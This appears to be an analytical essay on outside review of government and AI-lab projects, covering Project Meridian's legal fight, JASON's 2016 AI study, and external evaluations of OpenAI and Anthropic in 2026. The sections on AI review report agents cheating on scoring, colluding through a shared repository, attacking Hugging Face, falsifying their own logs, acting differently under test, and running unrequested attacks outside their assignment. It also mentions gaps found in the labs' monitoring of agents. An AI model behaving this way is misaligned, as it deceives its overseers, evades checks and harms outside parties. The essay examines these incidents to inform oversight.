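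One board is easier to run than two, and the work of the old boards did overlap. But the science board usually assessed whether a technology would work, while the innovation board mostly urged the department to adopt new technology faster. If the same people now do both, skeptical findings may become rarer, because it is awkward to call for more testing while pressing for speed. It is too early to judge the new board by its reports.

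The department chooses this body's members and can dismiss them, whatever it writes. The body can give expert advice to leaders who want it, and the science board showed over the years that such a body can tell its sponsor unwelcome things. But it does not replace a group whose members the sponsor cannot choose or dismiss.

### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned a study called Project Meridian: The Future of Warfare. He gave it until 28 January 2027 to forecast how warfare will develop, identify the weapons and technologies that American forces will need, and propose how to build, test and field them. According to MeriTalk, the co-directors he named are Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. Emil Michael, who now holds Griffin's old post, oversees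 the project, and MITRE manages it.

The panel has 21 members and is to look 10 to 20 years ahead at every kind of fighting, from underground to space. El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026) reports that the panel will deliver a public report of up to 30 pages, with classified annexes. The Pentagon gave 1 October, the day after the announcement, as the date of the full board's first meeting.

The Jasons would have declined this assignment, because nobody can calculate what an army will need in 2046. Meridian's job is therefore different from JASON's, and Hegseth had good reasons to consult people who build rockets and drones. Executives know better than most professors what industry could produce in ten years, but they would also like the Pentagon to buy it.

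SpaceX had won more than $8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2026 by early November, mostly to build and launch military satellites. Anduril has won about $25 billion, by the plaintiffs' count. The panel also includes Safra Catz of Oracle. Earlier advisers also had industry ties, but according to the lawsuit, 19 of Meridian's 21 members come from the private sector, and they advise the Pentagon on what to buy.

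The information that passes to the panel may matter as much as its advice. Truthout's *Pentagon Sued Over Hegseth's New "Future of Warfare" Committee Led by Musk* reports that Hegseth's memo told the Joint Staff and the armed services to hand over their research and plans. Few orders have given Pentagon advisers broader access. If the co-directors, Musk and Luckey, can read the material, they could learn years before their competitors what the services expect to want. MITRE's public invitation for comments promised that sending it ideas would give nobody an advantage in winning contracts, but the panel's members are in a different position from people who send in comments.

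### The lawsuit

The tabloid RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Hit With Explosive Pentagon Lawsuit Over Elon Musk's Role* (2026) reports that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) asked the Pentagon on 29 October to add an independent expert on government accountability to the panel. Four days later POGO sued, together with Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Public Citizen. Public Citizen's case against the Justice Department had led the Supreme Court to read FACA narrowly in 1989.

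CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) calls Meridian a "prototypical advisory committee". It says that the Pentagon set up the panel without a charter or public notice and has kept its meetings and records closed. It also argues that the membership is unbalanced because no member represents concerns about the public risks and costs of relying on AI and other new technologies in war. The groups want the court to strike down Hegseth's memo, stop the panel from meeting until it complies, and forbid the Pentagon to use its advice in the meantime.

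The Pentagon had answered some of this in October, before the lawsuit. It said that MITRE, not the co-directors, was responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that safeguards against conflicts of interest applied. It has not commented on the suit outside court.

Its answer is useful legally as well as politically. If MITRE is conducting a study and consulting some well-known people, the Pentagon can claim the same treatment that an appeals court gave the Food and Drug Administration's contractor-run panel in 1990. It could also strengthen its case by arguing that the members offer individual opinions and do not advise as a group. MITRE's announcement, in which outside experts "inform the development" of recommendations, fits that description.

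Hegseth's actions fit it much less well. He commissioned the study, told Michael to lead it, named the co-directors and set the deadline. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, objected in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was trying to make the panel out to be "some kind of contractor-like service", which was not how the memo described it. On the public evidence, the plaintiffs have the stronger argument here, because Meridian looks like the defense secretary's panel with a contractor added to it.

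The defense is also a weak answer to the conflict of interest, even if it succeeds in court. To overrule the co-directors, MITRE's staff would have to tell Hegseth that the people he chose had given him bad or self-interested advice, and MITRE depends on government work. The staff might do this on a narrow technical matter, but it is hard to imagine them rejecting the panel's main recommendations, and the Pentagon has not published the safeguards that would help them.

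On 16 November the groups asked the judge for an early decision and an order to preserve the records. POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026) argues that the panel's findings could influence military spending for years. Rob Weissman of Public Citizen predicted that the members would recommend buying much more of the weapons they make. He may well be right, but nobody can check until the panel's report appears.

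In her 23 November ruling on the records, Judge Amy Berman Jackson found the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The Pentagon had said that an order was unnecessary because it had already promised to keep everything relevant. Jackson was not satisfied, partly because nobody had told her how long MITRE keeps its files. She ordered the Pentagon to preserve emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes, and gave it two days to confirm that it had passed the order on to the members and the contractor. She then dismissed the request for an injunction as moot.

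As of early December, she does not appear to have publicly ruled on whether FACA applies to Meridian. The project can therefore continue, and unless she rules quickly, Hegseth will have its advice before anyone knows whether the panel was legal. If the plaintiffs win access to the records, the order would still help the public learn later how the members reached their recommendations.

### What the ruling could mean for JASON

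Jackson's description of Meridian would also fit JASON, which is more private in one respect. Hegseth announced Musk and Luckey by name, so critics could look up their contracts, but outsiders mostly have to trust that the Jasons have no financial conflicts.

A ruling against the Pentagon could therefore threaten JASON, depending on the grounds. If Jackson holds that FACA covers Meridian because the defense secretary created it and chose its leaders, the ruling would not threaten JASON, whose founders and members created the group and chose its leaders themselves. If she relies on the Pentagon's use of the panel's advice, or holds that hiring a contractor does not take a group outside the act, lawyers could make the same argument about JASON. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the act makes this less likely.

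A broad victory for the Pentagon would do more damage to outside advice in general. Any secretary could then pick a panel of friends or suppliers, have a contractor manage it and avoid the rules on balance and openness. JASON has used the same legal arrangement for decades to keep its sponsors at a distance, but the agencies did not choose its members, whereas in Meridian's case the secretary chose the panel.

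## What review of a secret AI project would require

In the summer of 2016, the office of the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering asked the Jasons how close researchers were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. Every briefing was unclassified, and the Pentagon did not describe any of the AI systems it was developing. The Jasons' answers are still useful evidence of how such a group handles AI, though some have held up better than others.

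### The Jasons on AI in 2016

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (JASON, 2017) answers four yes-or-no questions from the study's sponsor. The sponsor asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that a generally intelligent machine would need to acquire knowledge, and the Jasons replied, "Generally speaking, no." Asked whether researchers could build machines that reason and plan in large, uncertain settings, they said that self-driving cars could cope with some of these, but that this had nothing to do with general intelligence. They also said that nobody understood social thinking well enough to design systems that users would trust. The sponsor also asked whether anyone could check that AI systems would do what people wanted, a concern it took from an open letter that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed in 2015. The Jasons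 replied that methods for verifying AI were "at present, immature".

JASON advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on AGI and more on AI that helps people work. It wrote that, to most computer scientists, the "existential threats" attributed to AI seemed "at best uninformed".

JASON's engineering judgments have held up well. The group warned that neural networks were weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack, and that the Pentagon's testers would have to look for failures outside the behavior the testers expected. It also saw that only large organizations, with huge data sets and many chips, could do the most advanced research.

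The forecast was wrong. The Jasons considered deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, mostly separate from AGI and thought it might affect AGI "only modestly". In June 2017, five months after the report, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The most general AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on far more data than anyone used in 2016. People still dispute whether to call them AGI, but a single model can now write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems, whereas the Jasons had seen progress only in one domain at a time.

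Access to secret programs would probably not have prevented this mistake. When the Jasons reviewed the hafnium bomb, they could check the claim against accepted nuclear theory. They had no comparable theory for predicting which AI methods would keep improving, so they reported what most computer scientists thought. Of the 17 people who briefed them, nine were professors, seven were officials and one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a technology company. The professors included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who took the long-term dangers seriously, but the Jasons went with the majority.

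### What a briefing leaves out

The Jasons' usual briefings, documents and calculations work for reviewing a warhead because most of its physics follows known laws. They work less well for a neural network, because developers set up the training but do not write the behavior that results, and nobody can derive that behavior from equations. A reviewer has to observe the system and experiment on it.

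An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how much there is to observe. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents given these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared software repository. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the program that scored the exercises worked.

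Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They noticed that the word PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages and took it for a stage in the agents' plans. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been organizing much of the work. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts on that visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A group that attended one briefing in June and then left to write its report would have worked from incomplete transcripts and misunderstood PHASEONE.

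The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the records, though only on a small scale. Someone at OpenAI who summarized those records for a visiting committee could have unknowingly passed on the false entries.

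A reviewer needs the raw logs, including the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and access to the model without the safeguards its customers meet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. With them on, the testers would have learned more about the safeguards than about the model. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

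Tests alone are not enough, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this among the results of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI. So a reviewer also has to see what the model does when the developer's own staff use it for real work.

Training records can explain why a model misbehaves. A reviewer who has only seen a model cheat cannot tell whether its training rewarded cheating, and so cannot say whether the next model will cheat too. Incident reports help to establish how common a problem is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wanted them to keep systematic logs. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents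 of lost control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reviewers would need such logs to check that allegation.

A company's published account can also differ from its internal test results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data over about 11 weeks and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

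The team at OpenAI had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, nearly as much as a whole JASON study cost in 2019. Reviewers of a classified project would need similar computing power inside the secure building. The AI tools available there would probably come from the developer under review, and reviewers would have to consider whether those tools could be trusted to analyze related models.

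### Five months in a fast field

METR measures progress in AI by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time.

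If a sponsor and the Jasons agree on a question in late April, the Jasons deliver the answer on 1 October, about five months later. With a doubling time of D months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t ÷ D).

If a JASON study takes five months and the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four, that length grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, during the study. A model that could manage a ten-hour task when the Jasons accepted the question would have a successor that could manage a 24-hour task when they answered it. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which raises the factor to about 3.3. The older trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, lowers it to 1.6. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could confirm the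 24-hour figure with its present tests.

A longer horizon does not by itself make a model dangerous, and many findings would still be true after a summer. If reviewers discover that agents can falsify their own logs, that remains true until somebody fixes the logs. But a finding that a model cannot do something, such as run a hacking campaign without help, can be out of date before the sponsor reads it. JASON's 2007 conclusion that most plutonium pits would last a century was also reassuring, but it was less likely to go out of date because plutonium ages slowly and physicists know its decay rates.

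Publication adds to the delay. NNSA took more than four months to release JASON's plutonium summary in 2026, enough time for another doubling. METR and Redwood published their report about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but they gave up depth for speed and called their investigation brief. METR's study of Anthropic took longer and came out on 5 November, a week or two after its data ended. Both sets of reviewers could start when needed, while most Jasons have to teach until the summer.

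In that study, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Part of the evidence came from unreleased models, which outsiders normally don't see. Anyone who judges a secret project by its latest public model is therefore relying on old information.

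### Outside reviews in 2026

METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023 under nondisclosure agreements, and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call this work an audit. On 12 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September both companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under it, a company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

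Anthropic's terms became public in October, in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and elsewhere. OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Review | Access | Money | Control of publication | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; 70,000 messages and files | No fee; about $400,000 in model use | OpenAI could redact anything not already public | Report on 26 August |
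| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | No fee | METR drew its own conclusions; Anthropic redacted heavily | Report on 5 November |
| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | No fee | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | No separate report yet |
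| Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff; terms vary | METR takes no fee | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the limits on its work | None yet; Apollo's four months run until March 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra | Model before release, cyber safeguards off | British government | Terms not public | Results of simulated attacks, 28 September |
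| External auditor under the White House accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | No separate audit public |

Reviewers also attacked the companies' defenses. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, and that one employee each from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found vulnerabilities the companies hadn't known about.

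### Who controls the reviewers

The companies choose their reviewers. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. In a classified project, an agency would choose the reviewers and could also keep out a critic by refusing a clearance.

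The company usually sets the question, or at least its limits. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to certain dates and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for fixing the problems. METR's task in the November pilot is narrower than the one it proposed in October. METR had more freedom at Anthropic, where it asked whether the company was speeding up and how much of that was due to AI. The answer was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

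The two companies also differ over whom a reviewer can talk to. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors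 but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

Some OpenAI staff may hesitate to talk to reviewers at all. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public cannot tell who is right, but any colleague who believes Balesni and Korbak has a strong reason to keep quiet.

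The longest argument was over who would control the report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although their chief executives had promised evaluators independence in September. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and its terms with METR are now fairly generous. Newer evaluators have to accept less generous terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

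Redaction matters even without a veto. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow its research down, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. But the published report on Hugging Face opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without saying so in the text. A similar statement would have been useful in 2010, when the weapons laboratories' directors said that JASON's secret report gave a different impression from its summary.

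METR depends less on its subjects for money than JASON does. It relies on donations and, by its own account, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than agencies have ordered from JASON in over five years. But it cannot do its work without the companies' permission. In the Hugging Face report, METR said that it depended on good relations with companies and did not want to deter them from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced how it drafted and redacted the report. It stood by its conclusions. For an earlier study with several developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a "silent exit option" for the companies and a high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim. These are early signs of capture, and the public knows about them only because METR reported them.

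No law requires these arrangements, so each company could end its own. The November report on Anthropic still comes close to an independent challenge. METR had good access and contradicted a document the company had published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the report's conclusions. But the readers who could act on it were mostly Anthropic's own managers. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, and no official had a duty to decide whether she was right.

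### Whether a classified project needs cleared reviewers

The 2026 reviews covered company secrets, which a company can show to anyone it chooses. If the government classified an AI project, the developer could no longer do that. METR's staff would need clearances, and an official would have to agree that they had a need to know. A body like JASON, whose members already hold clearances, could review such a project.

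No detailed proposal for a cleared, JASON-like body on AI appears to be public as of early December 2026, though some proposals come close. In September 2024 the members of the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, and *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) considered how to make it rigorous and legitimate. An international panel could assess published research but would be unlikely to see American secrets. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. Officials with that power would need advice on when to use it. Congress may not need to create a new body to give that advice, since it told the Pentagon in 2019 to consult JASON on "existential" threats.

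People who think advisers are enough can point out that METR, without legal powers, corrected a company's public account and found gaps in two companies' monitoring. Engineers are likely to be franker with a visitor who cannot punish them, and a company that invites outsiders in has some interest in giving them what they need. If reviewers had a legal right to information, the company might leave its lawyers to supply the minimum. OpenAI called the Hugging Face investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts, which supports this argument. But both companies wanted to restore public confidence that summer. A developer with something worse to hide, or a secret agency with no public to reassure, would have less reason to invite reviewers in.

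The main argument for inspectors with legal powers is that a company could no longer choose the reviewer, dates and evidence just when it has most to lose. Advisers without such powers would still hear only about the incidents a developer chose to mention. When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter wanted the law to require an investigation once an incident passed a set level of severity. Such a law would not guarantee access, since the Energy Department has refused requests from its nuclear safety board despite a statute, but it would make a refusal visible to Congress. Inspectors also need standards to inspect against. OpenAI is right that few exist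 for AI, though a company could not reasonably rely on that for long.

Anyone who guards a secret will object that every additional reader is a risk. People familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators might carry their methods to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions that include a private version of need to know, under which researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to access. This rule is sensible, but a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a frontier model would be a harder opponent than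 any METR has reported.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also defended secrecy by arguing that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to limit what reviewers publish but hardly a reason to keep them out, since clearances let reviewers see secret work without disclosing it. The Jasons have seen warhead designs for decades, and the public quarrels about them have concerned their findings and membership, not leaks.

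Some also fear that reviewers will slow a project down while a rival moves ahead. Staff do have to find records and answer questions, often in the middle of a crisis. Yet while METR was studying Anthropic, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so any delay was small. A reviewer with the power to stop a project could delay it more. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, made a business case for oversight, arguing that a company whose models go rogue has a commercial problem too. In the same article, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and compared the reviewers unfavorably with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. Six people can probably examine one question well, as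 METR did with the pace of research.

The hardest objection to answer is that the competent people all have ties to the developers. JASON noticed in 2017 that the most advanced research was moving into a few large organizations, and most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it there. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on its safety methods before it became an assessor. Goodfire's main audience in the pilot will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it as much a supplier as a reviewer. The government has had the same difficulty. Congress set up a $10 million commission on AI and national security whose 15 members included senior technology executives and whose chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google (AIwire, *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order*, 2019). Project Meridian also relies on executives.

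As a partial remedy for conflicts of interest, evaluators have proposed that nobody should review a developer with whom they have other significant business. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude Accenture from reviewing Anthropic and still allow METR, which uses models for free but takes no fees. The companies have also discussed a rule against working at two developers at the same time. That would do more harm, because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and there are few organizations like it. The nuclear record is mildly encouraging. The veteran weapons designers on JASON's 1995 panel had ties to their laboratories, yet they advised that the country could do without nuclear testing. However, their discipline had decades of shared test data, and their laboratories were not about to sell shares.
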